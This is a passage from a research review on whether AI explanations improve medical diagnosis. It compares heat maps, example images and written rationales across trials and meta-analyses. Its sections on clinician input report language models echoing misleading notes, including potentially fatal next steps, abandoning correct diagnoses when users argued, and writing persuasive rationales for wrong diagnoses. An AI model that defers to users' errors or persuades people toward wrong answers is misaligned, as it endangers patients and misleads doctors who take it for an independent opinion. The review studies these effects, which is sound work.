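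People using the procedure therefore accept more good AI answers but catch fewer bad ones. They were 10.4 points more accurate than people given ordinary advice when the AI was right, and 11.9 points less accurate when it was wrong. At those rates, the procedure improves overall accuracy if the AI is right more than about 53% of the time (11.9/22.3). But it would be less useful to a hospital that keeps doctors in charge mainly to catch the AI's errors. The procedure also needs a second person in 20% to 49% of cases, and some of its advantage may come from that extra judgement. A fairer test would compare it with two doctors who both see the AI's advice.

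Explanations can improve decisions even if a different procedure improves them more. Suppose doctors score 76% with AI advice alone, 80% with advice and a heat map, and 83% with the procedure. The heat map still adds four percentage points, so it would be worth having in a hospital that can't spare the second doctor the procedure requires.

### Alternatives that include reasons

Some proposed alternatives are hard to distinguish from explanations. Solomon, Jalilian and colleagues (2024), in *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology*, criticize heat maps because physicians can't use them to verify a diagnosis. Their software shows the AI's diagnosis next to four X-rays that physicians have confirmed as examples of it, and the user compares these with the patient's X-ray. The researchers present this as verification, but it is also an example-based explanation.

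The test included 69 physicians, 25 of them radiologists. Each physician diagnosed 12 chest X-rays, three with each kind of support. The AI was correct on two-thirds of the images.

| What physicians saw | Right when the AI was right | Right when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 45% | 24% |
| Diagnosis only | 64% | 27% |
| Diagnosis and heat map | 65% | 25% |
| Diagnosis and four confirmed examples | 69% | 27% |

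When the AI was right, the examples did five points better than the diagnosis alone, but the 95% intervals (57% to 81% and 51% to 76%) mostly overlap. When the AI was wrong, the examples made no difference. This may be the same problem as in Fok and Weld's maze with three exits, since the examples show only the disease that the AI suggested.

In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave 70 physicians a GPT-4 system that also relied heavily on reasons. They used the same written cases and scoring as Goh and colleagues, whose participants had gained little from an ordinary chatbot. The system analysed each case, compared its diagnoses with the physician's, pointed out where they disagreed and criticized each diagnosis. Physicians could then discuss the case with it. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and the other group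 answered first.

Physicians scored 85% when the AI answered first and 82% when they answered first, compared with 75% using conventional resources. GPT-4 alone averaged 87%, so neither group did better than the AI. The 75% comes from the initial answers of the group that later consulted the AI, so some of that group's improvement may have come from reconsidering the cases. The physicians also had more experience with AI, as 8% had never used a generative model, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

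The trial can't show how much GPT-4's reasons and criticisms contributed, because no group saw its diagnoses without them. It does suggest that a structured comparison helps more than an open-ended chat. But in the group that answered first, scores for the final diagnosis and next steps fell in 8% of cases after physicians consulted the AI.

Answering first had no clear benefit in this trial. The three-point difference in overall scores could be due to chance, and physicians who saw the AI's analysis first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. This may be because the physicians who answered first also influenced the AI.

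### When the doctor's answer changes the AI's

Physicians who went first pasted their own answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had told GPT-4 to disregard these answers in its own analysis, but it did not always comply. In a sample of 58 cases, half from each group, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the AI's own list 48% of the time when the physician went first and 3% when the AI did.

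Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, using 61 published cases and 21 versions of eight language models. Each model analysed a case alone, then with an expert's notes, and then with misleading notes that left out the right diagnosis. The expert's notes made the models 20.4 percentage points more likely to list the right diagnosis, although the models may partly have copied it from the notes. The misleading notes made them 5.4 points less likely to list it on average, with a drop of 29.8 points for GPT-4o and hardly any change for Gemini 3 Pro.

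The misleading notes also proposed next steps, some of which clinicians had rated as potentially fatal. On average, the models repeated 32% of the potentially fatal steps at least once in 20 attempts, and 5% of them in more than half of the attempts. A doctor who proposed such a step could then read it in the AI's analysis, with reasons, and take it for an independent second opinion. The notes were part of a simulation, so the study doesn't show how often real doctors would be misled.

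Giving reasons to a model also affected its answers. When a simulated clinician argued for a plausible but wrong diagnosis, GPT-5 without its reasoning mode abandoned the right one 45.7% of the time if the argument included reasons and 16.5% of the time if it didn't. Claude Sonnet 4.5 abandoned the right diagnosis less often when the argument included reasons (42.9%) than when it didn't (73.9%).

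Lopez and colleagues found that three models recovered the accuracy they had lost because of misleading notes when the notes began with a warning that the clinician was not confident in her reasoning. The models still benefited from expert notes. But the warning did not reliably stop GPT-5 from repeating the most dangerous suggestions. For models that are easily swayed, the researchers recommend getting the AI's analysis before entering the doctor's.

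A hospital can run the model on the case alone and still have its doctors commit to a diagnosis first. Its software could save the model's output and show it only after the doctor has entered her own diagnosis.

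## Do explanations add accuracy beyond the advice alone?

On average, adding explanations to advice seems to make decisions only slightly more accurate. The best estimate comes from Haag, who pooled 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people chose from set answers, so each decision was either right or wrong.

| Comparison | Participants | Pooled effect (95% CI) | Variation beyond chance (I²) |
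|---|---|---|---|
| Advice with explanation and no AI | about 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| Advice with explanation and advice alone | about 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

The effects are *standardized mean differences*. Haag divided the gap between two groups' average accuracy by the standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varies from person to person. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, people with explained advice would score about 5.2 points higher than people with no AI, but only 0.9 points higher (interval 0.1 to 1.6) than people with advice alone. Subtracting one effect from the other wouldn't give the exact effect of the advice, because the two comparisons use partly different studies. But the difference between the effects is large enough to support Haag's conclusion that most of the benefit comes from the AI's advice.

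Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) had earlier analyzed only nine articles in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found that people made better decisions with explained AI advice than with no help, but found no significant effect of explanations compared with the AI's predictions alone. According to Haag, their estimate for explanations was about as small as his, and it probably missed significance because there were so few studies. Haag's newer analysis is therefore consistent with theirs, but has enough data to detect an effect of that size.

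I², the share of the variation between results that chance can't account for, was 50%, so the effect of explanations clearly differed between experiments. However, when Haag removed five unusual results out of 68, I² fell to 15% and the pooled effect hardly changed (0.10). Most of the experiments are therefore consistent with a small benefit, while a few had quite different results. Haag thinks these few probably reflect differences in context. A hospital buying one product for one task would want to know which differences matter, because the average of all 68 results may not apply to it.

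The analysis also leaves out two kinds of evidence that matter for medicine. It covers feature attributions, counterfactuals and similar past cases, but not written rationales like those in Spitzer and colleagues' radiology trial. It also excludes experiments in which the same person worked both with and without explanations, a design used in many studies of doctors.

### Weaker studies found larger gains

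Haag also graded each study's *risk of bias*, the chance that its design or reporting distorted the result. He used a standard checklist for randomized trials, which includes how researchers assigned people to groups, whether they dropped participants afterwards, and whether they planned the analysis in advance. He rated 17 studies as low risk, 12 as raising some concerns and four as high risk.

| Risk of bias | Effect of explanations over advice alone (95% CI) |
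|---|---|
| Low | 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) |
| Some concerns | 0.11 (−0.04 to 0.25) |
| High | 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) |

The differences between the three rows are statistically significant (P = 0.02). Haag also calls the effect in the middle row significant, which is inconsistent with an interval that includes zero, but the overall pattern doesn't depend on that row. The evidence for any average benefit depends partly on the four high-risk studies. Without them, the pooled effect falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15.

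A weak study design could make explanations look more helpful than they are. Suppose researchers exclude everyone who answered too quickly. In the group shown heat maps, this removes the people who never looked at them. In the advice-only group, where there is less to look at, quick answers are more normal and the researchers would exclude fewer people. They would then be comparing the more careful members of one group with nearly everyone in the other.

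There are reasons not to rely too heavily on this pattern. Four studies are very few, and they may have used tasks on which explanations really do help more. In the comparison with no AI, the low-risk studies found larger effects than the studies with some concerns (0.62 against 0.37), so poor design doesn't inflate every result in this literature. A test for publication bias found no sign that small studies with disappointing results were missing. On the other hand, Haag's standard for "low risk" was fairly lenient, because he accepted studies whose only problem was that they hadn't published a plan.

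### The type of explanation

Haag found no significant difference between the effects of different kinds of explanation (P = 0.49). Compared with advice alone, feature attributions had an effect of 0.11 (95% CI 0.02 to 0.19), similar past cases 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27) and counterfactuals −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21).

Only the effect of feature attributions is significant, but this doesn't make them the best choice. Their interval is simply the narrowest, and it overlaps almost entirely with the other two. Haag's conclusion that the type of explanation does not systematically affect performance is a little too strong. The interval for counterfactuals runs from −0.26 to 0.21, so they could do more harm than feature attributions do good, or help twice as much as feature attributions do. The data don't support confident advice to choose one type over another.

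Haag suggests that the fit between explanation and task matters more than the type of explanation. A counterfactual requires the reader to imagine a different case, which might suit someone learning how a model works but only slow down someone who has to sort X-rays quickly. Fok and Weld similarly argue that the same type of explanation may allow checking on one task but not on another. Haag's suggestion would also explain why every type looks mediocre when results are averaged over tasks, but it is still an interpretation of the pattern and was not tested in the pooled data.

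Chu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal presentation of decision explanations*, had 22 general practitioners diagnose lung conditions with a conversational AI that presented its reasons as a decision tree, a flowchart, a table or highlighted text. The format changed how long the doctors took, how hard they found the work and how much they trusted the system, but it had no significant effect on accuracy. Accuracy had little room to improve, since the doctors were right 97.5% of the time with the more reliable version of the AI and 95.5% with the less reliable one. No doctor saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation, so all four formats could have helped equally or not at all.

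### Beating the better of the two

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024, Nature Human Behaviour) pooled 74 studies and compared people working with AI to whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. On average, the combination did worse. It tended to beat people alone when they were better at the task than the AI, but to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Whether the AI gave explanations made no detectable difference to how the combination compared.

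Explanations can improve on advice alone even when the AI would have done better by itself. The result therefore doesn't show that explanations don't work, although it is sometimes taken as evidence of that.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, went back to the same 74 studies to see whether people had had any chance to learn how good the AI was. Mostly they hadn't. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the studies had conditions in which participants found out the right answer after each case. The researchers then sorted the results for explained advice by whether people got this feedback:

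| Explained advice | Results pooled | Combination compared with the better of the two (95% credible interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 148 | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) |
| With feedback | 24 | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

Feedback made no clear difference when the advice came without explanations. Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback whether to believe the AI. This is plausible, because a radiologist who sees a heat map highlight a rib, and then learns that the AI was wrong, knows what to look for next time.

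But none of the 74 studies randomly gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others, so the difference could come from something else about the few studies that offered it. The comparison is also with the better of the person or the AI working alone, not with people given advice without explanations. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' study got feedback and did better than either people or the AI alone, whether or not they saw explanations, so beating both doesn't show that explanations helped.

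Even if feedback is the key, many doctors don't get it as quickly or as reliably as these participants did.

### Medical studies that measured each step

Several studies have measured clinicians' performance with no AI, then with advice, then with advice and an explanation.

*Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024) asked neurosurgeons to decide whether brain tumours were glioblastomas, the most aggressive grade. *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy* (Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak, 2024) had radiologists, oncologists and others diagnose breast ultrasound images. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared clinicians' insulin doses with those of an expert panel. *Assessing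 the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) asked sleep specialists to mark brief disturbances in overnight recordings.

| Study | Clinicians | No AI | Advice | Advice and explanation | Effect of the explanation (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumours (Jin and colleagues) | 35 | 82.5% right | 87.7% | 88.5% with heat maps | +0.8 points (about −0.9 to 2.5) |
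| Breast images (Rezaeian and colleagues) | 28 | Lower than with AI | 73.6% right | 74.1% with probabilities | +0.5 points (about −4.6 to 5.6) |
| | | | | 66.3% with tumour location added | −7.3 points (about −12.4 to −2.2) |
| | | | | 66.8% with location and its certainty | −6.8 points (about −11.9 to −1.7) |
| Insulin doses (He and colleagues) | 8 | Off by 1.14 units | 1.01 units | 0.89 units | 0.12 units closer, not significant |
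| Sleep recordings (Kraft and colleagues) | 8 | – | – | – | Median about 30% better than advice alone, as a later check |

The intervals are approximate and follow from the published P-values, on the assumption that these come from standard tests.

In a larger study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda and colleagues (2024) took 116 clinicians through the same three steps. Explanations increased the clinicians' confidence in their diagnoses and their trust in the system, but did not make them significantly more accurate than when they saw only the AI's diagnosis.

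Overall, the results look close to Haag's average, though the sleep study is well above it and the breast study is below. The clearest case is the neurosurgeons, whose accuracy rose by 5.2 points when they saw the AI's prediction and by less than one more point when they saw the heat map. They changed their minds only when they disagreed with the AI, so their answers moved closer to its answers, and their final accuracy was almost exactly the same as the AI's (88.0%).

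The heat maps in Jin and colleagues' study probably didn't fail because they misrepresented the model. The researchers tested 16 methods of producing them and picked the one that best reflected how the model reached its predictions. They think the heat maps failed because coloured regions don't show a doctor what about the tumour mattered, and Ghassemi and colleagues make the same criticism. The neurosurgeons rated each heat map from 0 to 10 by how well it matched their own judgement. Among the four examples published, one heat map for a wrong prediction scored 6.65 and one for a right prediction scored 3.13, so a neurosurgeon who trusted the AI only when its heat map looked sensible would have been wrong in both cases. The researchers chose these examples to show the range, so they don't establish how often this happens.

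The sleep study is the most encouraging, and its design may explain why. Practitioners benefited most when they scored a recording themselves before using the AI to check their work. Explanations may be more useful to someone who already has an answer and is looking for mistakes in it. However, the "transparent" version of the AI also displayed its confidence and the threshold it used for flagging an event, which the ordinary version did not. Some of the 30% could come from seeing the AI's confidence rather than its explanation. The transparent version also took more time to use.

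### What a null result can rule out

Most of these comparisons found no statistically significant difference. Such a result shows that explanations make little or no difference to accuracy only if the confidence interval excludes effects large enough to matter.

In the breast study, adding probabilities to the AI's diagnosis raised accuracy by 0.5 points, with an interval from about −4.6 to 5.6. (The probabilities show how sure the AI is, not why, but the researchers counted them as a first level of explanation.) The result makes a 10-point improvement very unlikely. It is compatible with the 0.9-point gain that Haag's average would imply, with a four-point gain, which many hospitals would pay for, and with a four-point loss, which should stop them from buying.

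The neurosurgeons' result was also not significant, but it is more informative. Each neurosurgeon judged the same scans with and without the heat map, which removes most of the noise from differences in skill between doctors. The interval of about −0.9 to 2.5 points rules out a large benefit on this task, but not a small one. Halving the width of an interval takes roughly four times as much data, which is why the sample sizes worked out earlier for detecting a five-point gain ran to hundreds of radiologists.

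The insulin study had only eight clinicians, so it could have missed a sizeable effect. Adding explanations to the advice reduced the average error by about as much as the advice alone had. Neither reduction was statistically significant by itself, but the combined reduction was. These results don't show that explanations fail to help with insulin doses, and the combined improvement can't be credited to explanations alone.

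### Explanation or practice?

All the neurosurgeons saw each scan first on its own, then with the AI's prediction, then with the heat map, so the 0.8 points include any benefit of looking a third time.

The same problem affects the insulin study. Clinicians saw the same 40 patients three times, at least a week apart, always with explanations last. Their average error fell by 0.13 units from the first round to the second and by 0.12 from the second to the third. The advice might account for the first drop and the explanations for the second, but we would also expect steady improvement from people getting used to the task.

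In the breast study, accuracy fell when the system began to show the tumour's location. Practice can't explain the drop, since it should have made the clinicians better. But because the order was fixed, they had already diagnosed 30 images by then and may have been tired. The later sets of ten images may also have been harder, or the AI may have got more of them wrong. Any of these would look like harm from the explanation, so although the drop is large enough to worry about, it isn't good evidence that showing a tumour's location misleads doctors.

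A second paper, apparently with the same 28 clinicians, suggests that overreliance may have contributed to this result. *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan, 2025) reports that high confidence scores made clinicians trust the AI more and rely on it too much, which lowered their accuracy. When the scores were low, clinicians agreed with the AI less and took longer.

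The insulin study included an extra test that gives some evidence about whether the content of explanations matters. In ten cases, the researchers secretly replaced the explanations with faulty ones, made by shuffling which factors had raised or lowered the dose. The benefit shrank and in some cases reversed. If clinicians had only been reassured by the presence of an explanation, the faulty ones should have worked as well as the real ones. But the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so part of the drop could mean only that the faulty explanations made clinicians less confident.

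The real explanations in that study were also unusual. After doctors reviewed earlier versions, the engineers built medical knowledge into the method so that it could no longer show a rise in blood sugar, for example, as a reason to lower the dose. This made the explanations more sensible to clinicians, but it may also have made them less faithful to the model, because if the model did respond to blood sugar in the wrong way, the error would be harder to detect.

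Two trials described earlier avoid the problem of order by randomly assigning clinicians to see heat maps or not. Heat maps raised accuracy by an estimated 4.7 points among the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' trial. Among the Michigan clinicians who had an accurate model, the estimated gain was only about 1.5 points, which could be due to chance.

### How good the medical evidence is

Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, searched five databases for studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. They found 51 and rated only eight (15.7%) at low risk of bias. They excluded another 90 articles at the last stage of the search, mainly because no healthcare professional had evaluated the explanations.

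The figure of eight depends partly on how the reviewers treated small studies. They rated any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high-risk, however well designed, and allowed a low-risk rating only with 20 or more. They admit that these cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. A small sample makes a study imprecise but not necessarily biased, so some of the other 43 may have been sound but too small to show much. The insulin and sleep studies, with eight clinicians each, could not have passed. The distinction may matter little to a hospital, since neither a biased study nor an imprecise one is a good basis for a purchase.

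The reviewers also suggest that explanations that used similar past cases or medical concepts improved clinicians' performance as well as their opinions in several studies, while feature attributions more often improved only their opinions. Haag found no such difference, and if anything, feature attributions did better in his estimates. His result should carry more weight for now because he pooled measured effects from experiments with comparison groups, whereas the review summarized a mix of studies, including surveys and interviews. The reviewers' suggestion is still worth testing in a trial.

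### What the average hides

All of these figures measure overall accuracy, so gains when the advice was right can hide losses when it was wrong. This may have happened with the radiologists in Senoner and colleagues' study. The averages also combine people who respond differently to explanations. In Nicolson and colleagues' study of pregnancy scans, some clinicians did worse with explanations than without them.

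Haag wanted to test whether the effect of explanations depends on the AI's accuracy, but too few studies reported what he needed. This is a serious gap, because very different behaviour can produce the same small average. Suppose two hospitals each have an AI that is right 80% of the time, and explanations raise accuracy by 0.9 points in both:

| Change with explanations | Hospital A | Hospital B |
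|---|---|---|
| Right decisions when the AI is right | +5 points | No change |
| Right decisions when the AI is wrong | −15.5 points | +4.5 points |
| Overall, with an AI that is right 80% of the time | +0.9 points | +0.9 points |
| Overall, with an AI that is right 70% of the time | −1.2 points | +1.4 points |

Explanations could improve doctors' accuracy by persuading them to agree with the AI or by helping them catch its mistakes. A meta-analysis of overall accuracy would not distinguish between these effects, although only the second would still help if the AI became less accurate.

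## Does the effect depend on who reads the explanation?

When an AI's written explanation cites a mole's irregular border, a dermatologist can judge whether that is a sign of melanoma. Someone without medical training may not know how irregular a harmless mole can be, and may notice the irregularity only because the explanation mentioned it. The same explanation could therefore help an expert check the AI's advice but persuade a novice to accept it.

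Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this idea on lay people, doctors and medical students in the preprint *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*. *Nature Medicine* published it in August 2026 under a different title. The main results that Digital Health Insights reported from the published version match the preprint's.

### The skin experiments

The 623 lay people looked at photographs of moles and decided whether each was a melanoma or harmless. The 153 primary care physicians, who had practiced for six years on average, and the 320 medical students had a harder task. They looked at photographs of various skin diseases and typed in the three diagnoses they thought most likely, using an auto-complete list of 445 diseases.

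Everyone judged 12 photographs. The AI was right on exactly ten of them for each lay person (83.3%) and on an average of 9.5 for each physician (79.2%). In each experiment, the researchers randomly assigned people to eight groups, which combined four kinds of AI output with two timings. The advice-only output gave the AI's diagnosis and confidence. The other three kinds gave the diagnosis with a heat map, with three similar photographs that had the same label, or with a written rationale. For each kind, some people decided before they saw the output and others saw it from the start.

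One model made the diagnoses, and Xu and colleagues told GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that can read images, to justify each one in a few bullet points and write nothing else. The written rationales therefore accompanied the same advice as the other explanations. But GPT-4V had to justify wrong diagnoses as well as right ones, and the researchers acknowledge that their instructions may have made it sound confident.

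### Lay people gained more and lost more

With the AI's help, lay people's accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8%. The kind of explanation affected how far they followed the AI:

| What lay people saw | Change when the AI was right, in points | Change when the AI was wrong | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Advice and heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Advice and similar photographs | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
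| Advice and written rationale | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

Lay people gained the most from right advice and lost the most from wrong advice when it came with a written rationale, as the persuasion view predicts. Compared with advice alone, neither the extra gain (P = 0.18) nor the extra loss (P = 0.11) was statistically significant by itself, but rationales significantly widened the gap in performance between right and wrong advice (P = 0.032). This is reasonable evidence that rationales made lay people follow the AI more, though the size of each effect is uncertain.

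In one case, the AI mistook an odd-looking but harmless mole for a melanoma. GPT-4V's rationale included the line "The shape of one half does not match the other half". Xu and colleagues say that GPT-4V rarely invented features and more often cited ones that were ambiguous or only partly present, which a lay person could look for and appear to find. They suggest that a rationale is persuasive because it gives readers a complete story, whereas readers have to interpret a heat map or compare similar photographs themselves.

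Three dermatologists rated the explanations for correctness and usefulness. When the AI was right, people who saw poor rationales improved by about 11 points more than people who saw poor heat maps, so the rationales seem to have worked even when they contained little of value. Zewe goes further in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News), writing that lay people found explanations more convincing when they were vague or generic. The preprint's comparison doesn't show this, because it was between poor rationales and other kinds of poor explanation, not between poor and good rationales.

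### How accurate the AI has to be

Xu and colleagues don't calculate a break-even point, but their averages imply one. Compared with advice alone, rationales added 4.8 points when the AI was right (13.4 − 8.6) and cost 6.5 points when it was wrong (21.1 − 14.6). They therefore improve overall accuracy only if the AI is right more than

6.5 / (4.8 + 6.5) ≈ 57.5%

of the time. At the study's 83.3%, this gives rationales an advantage of 2.9 points. The advantage would grow to 4.2 points with an AI that was right 95% of the time, and become a loss of about 0.9 points with one that was right half the time.

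The calculation assumes that people would react the same way to a better or worse AI, which they may not. The result is also imprecise because the gain and the loss are both uncertain. Even the 2.9-point advantage in the study could be due to chance (P = 0.10).

On the same figures, advice alone makes lay people less accurate than they would be without AI if the AI is right less than about 63% of the time (14.6/23.2). For advice with rationales, the threshold is about 61% (21.1/34.5). Both thresholds are above 57.5%, the AI accuracy beyond which rationales help more than advice alone. So on these estimates, any AI accurate enough to help lay people would help them more with rationales, despite the larger losses when it was wrong.

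That conclusion depends on treating all errors as equally bad. The AI raised lay people's accuracy by 11.1 points on harmless moles but by only 0.5 points on melanomas, which could be chance, so most of the benefit was fewer false alarms. Someone who believes the AI when it wrongly labels a melanoma harmless may delay treatment, so a few extra errors of that kind could outweigh many avoided visits to the doctor. When the AI was wrong, rationales also made lay people's confidence a worse guide to their accuracy, which may make them less likely to seek a second opinion.

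Xu and colleagues suggest showing lay people similar photographs instead of rationales, because comparing images takes active thought. But wrong advice reduced accuracy by 17.0 points among people who saw similar photographs and by 14.6 points among people who saw the advice alone. These figures don't support choosing photographs over no explanation to limit the harm from wrong advice.

### Whether physicians did best without explanations

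The physicians found their task very difficult. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time, and one of their three diagnoses was right 16.1% of the time. The AI's help raised these figures by 21.5 and 43.5 percentage points.

Zewe reports that clinicians "performed best when given only a model's prediction". They did improve most with advice alone, but the groups didn't start level. The researchers' regression, which adjusts for characteristics such as age and experience, gives these estimates for the first diagnosis:

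| What physicians saw | Improvement with AI, in points (95% CI) | Starting accuracy, compared with the advice-only group | Final accuracy, compared with the advice-only group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 25.8 (16.8 to 34.9) | – | – |
| Advice and heat map | 21.6 (12.7 to 30.5) | +6.0 | +1.8 |
| Advice and similar photographs | 21.0 (11.2 to 30.7) | +7.4 | +2.6 |
| Advice and written rationale | 17.7 (9.0 to 26.4) | +7.0 | −1.1 |

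The last column follows from the other two. The advice-only group happened to start with the lowest accuracy, so it had more room to improve, and it finished about level with the others. Because the researchers assigned physicians to groups at random, final accuracy is a fair comparison, and it shows little sign that explanations did harm.

The improvement was 8.1 points smaller with rationales than with advice alone, but the difference wasn't significant. (The preprint gives the P-value as 0.268 in its text and 0.205 in a supplementary table.) The interval runs from a loss of 20.7 points, which would be a strong reason to hide the rationales, to a gain of 4.4, which would be a reason to show them, so the experiment doesn't settle which a clinic should do.

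Rationales may have helped physicians judge how confident to be. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was 0.49 for physicians with rationales and 0.08 for physicians without AI, though some of that difference could come from the AI's advice rather than the rationales. There is better evidence from cases where the AI was wrong. Physicians' confidence in those cases matched their accuracy better with rationales than with the other three kinds of output. Physicians also became more confident overall with rationales or heat maps, but not significantly so with advice alone.

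### Whether physicians resisted the AI's errors

When the AI was wrong, physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whatever kind of explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that medical expertise protected them, because physicians check an explanation against what they already know, while lay people use it to form an opinion.

However, physicians were right only 11.5% of the time without AI, so wrong advice could not have lowered their accuracy by much more than 11.5 points. Lay people were right 69.7% of the time without AI, and wrong advice with rationales lowered that by 21.1 points, or roughly 30% of their right answers. If physicians had lost the same share, their accuracy would have fallen by about 3.5 points. About 38 physicians, a quarter of the total, saw rationales, and each saw about 2.5 wrong diagnoses. A 3.5-point drop would therefore have meant about three fewer right answers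 in the whole group, which is too few to detect.

Accuracy also misses much of the overreliance in a task with so many possible answers. Suppose a physician mistakes a Lyme disease rash for eczema, then changes her answer to psoriasis because the AI suggests it. She has followed bad advice, but her accuracy hasn't changed because she was already wrong. In the lay people's task, which had only two possible answers, anyone who switched to the AI's wrong answer must have given up the right one. A better test of the physicians' resistance to bad advice would count how often they adopted the AI's wrong diagnosis.

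The medical students offer a fairer comparison because they did the same task as the physicians. Xu and colleagues called participants "deferential" if they got no answers right when the AI was wrong. The share of deferential participants was 6.7 percentage points higher among students than among physicians (95% CI 0.4 to 13.0). *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Xu's department, Columbia University's DBMI, says resistance to errors "scaled directly with real-world clinical experience".

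This measure can't distinguish deference from ignorance, because someone who ignored the AI but didn't know the diagnoses would also get every image wrong that the AI got wrong. If a physician working without any influence from the AI has an 11.5% chance of being right on each image, and the AI is wrong on two, the chance that she gets both wrong is 0.885², or 78%. Most physicians who never deferred would therefore count as deferential. The students' higher share could mean that they trusted the AI more or that they knew less dermatology.

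The same flaw also affects the finding that deferential participants were less accurate before they saw any advice. Among lay people, deferential participants started at 65.8% accuracy and the others at 72.5%. Xu and colleagues conclude that the people who most need help are also the easiest to mislead. That may be true, but less skilled people are more likely to meet this definition of deference even if they ignore the AI.

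### When physicians see the AI first

Final accuracy did not clearly differ between people who decided first and people who saw the AI first. After the second round of decisions, the two groups were within about half a point of each other among lay people and within two points among physicians.

Seeing the AI's diagnosis first raised the share of deferential participants. Among lay people, the share rose by 8.4 percentage points on average, though the increase was not significant for any kind of explanation. The largest increase among physicians was 19 points, in the group shown rationales. Columbia DBMI presents this as a weak point in physicians' resistance, and Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before they see the AI's. But the 153 physicians were split into eight groups of about 19, so 19 points is about four people. The recommendation is sensible and fits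 the earlier finding that cognitive forcing reduced overreliance, but these figures add little support for it.

### Doctors misled by text

In another experiment, written explanations did mislead people with medical training. *Fool Me Once?* (Kayser, Menzat and colleagues, 2024) tested 85 doctors and medical students who had learned to read chest X-rays but weren't specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 X-rays. For each one, the AI suggested one finding, such as pneumonia, and the participant said whether it was definitely present, maybe present or absent. The suggestion came alone for 20 X-rays, with a heat map for 20, with a written explanation for 20 and with both for 20. The AI was right 70% of the time. Participants believed they were using four different AI models, but the same model made every suggestion.

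Over all cases, the four conditions did not differ significantly. When the AI was wrong, however, people were 6.2 points less accurate with text alone than with heat maps alone, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time with text alone, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions.

The model learned to write the explanations from real radiology reports, so they expressed as much certainty as radiologists usually do. Instructions to leave out caveats therefore can't explain the overreliance here, though they might in the skin experiments.

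Kayser and colleagues also asked three radiologists to rate how much correct medical information each explanation contained. An explanation could rate highly even when the AI's suggestion was wrong. For example, the AI wrongly suggested bleeding in the lungs for one patient, but the radiologists rated its explanations highly, and participants tended to agree with the AI. In another case, it wrongly suggested a partly collapsed lung, and its poor explanations helped participants notice the mistake.

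Explanations helped when their quality matched the advice, with good explanations for right advice and poor ones for wrong advice. In those cases, people who saw both text and a heat map were 6.3 points more accurate than people who saw advice alone. When the quality didn't match, heat maps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points. A doctor can't tell in advance which kind of case she has, so a hospital can't show explanations only when they would help. It could try to improve the match, for instance by designing systems whose explanations get visibly worse when the advice is wrong.

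When correct advice came with a poor explanation, people were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heat maps, apparently because poor text was less likely to put them off the advice. The lay people responded similarly to poor rationales. Participants also guessed that the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the AI with text, although the two were equally accurate.

So medical training doesn't reliably protect people from persuasive text. The results may differ from those for Xu and colleagues' physicians because the tasks differed. A doctor who correctly sees no pneumonia on an X-ray can be persuaded to change that answer, but a physician who has no idea what a rash is doesn't have a correct answer to abandon.

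### Specialists and non-specialists

According to Nicolson and colleagues' summary of *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023), physicians who weren't specialists in reading X-rays could benefit from explanations, while the specialists did not improve significantly. This is the opposite of what we would expect if explanations most help the people best able to check them.

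One reason could be that specialists already read the X-rays well and had less to gain. The benefit appeared with correct advice, as the study's title indicates. The explanation might have helped non-specialists find something they had missed, or it might only have made the advice more convincing. Testing them with wrong advice would distinguish these possibilities, because only readers who used the explanation to examine the X-ray would also be better able to reject bad advice.

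Specialists can benefit from explanations too. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* reports an eye-tracking study in which 76 dermatologists diagnosed melanoma with an AI's predictions alone and with explanations added. Their balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with explanations, a statistically significant gain (P = 0.013). Their accuracy with predictions alone was far from perfect, which left room for explanations to help.

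### Clinicians in the same job

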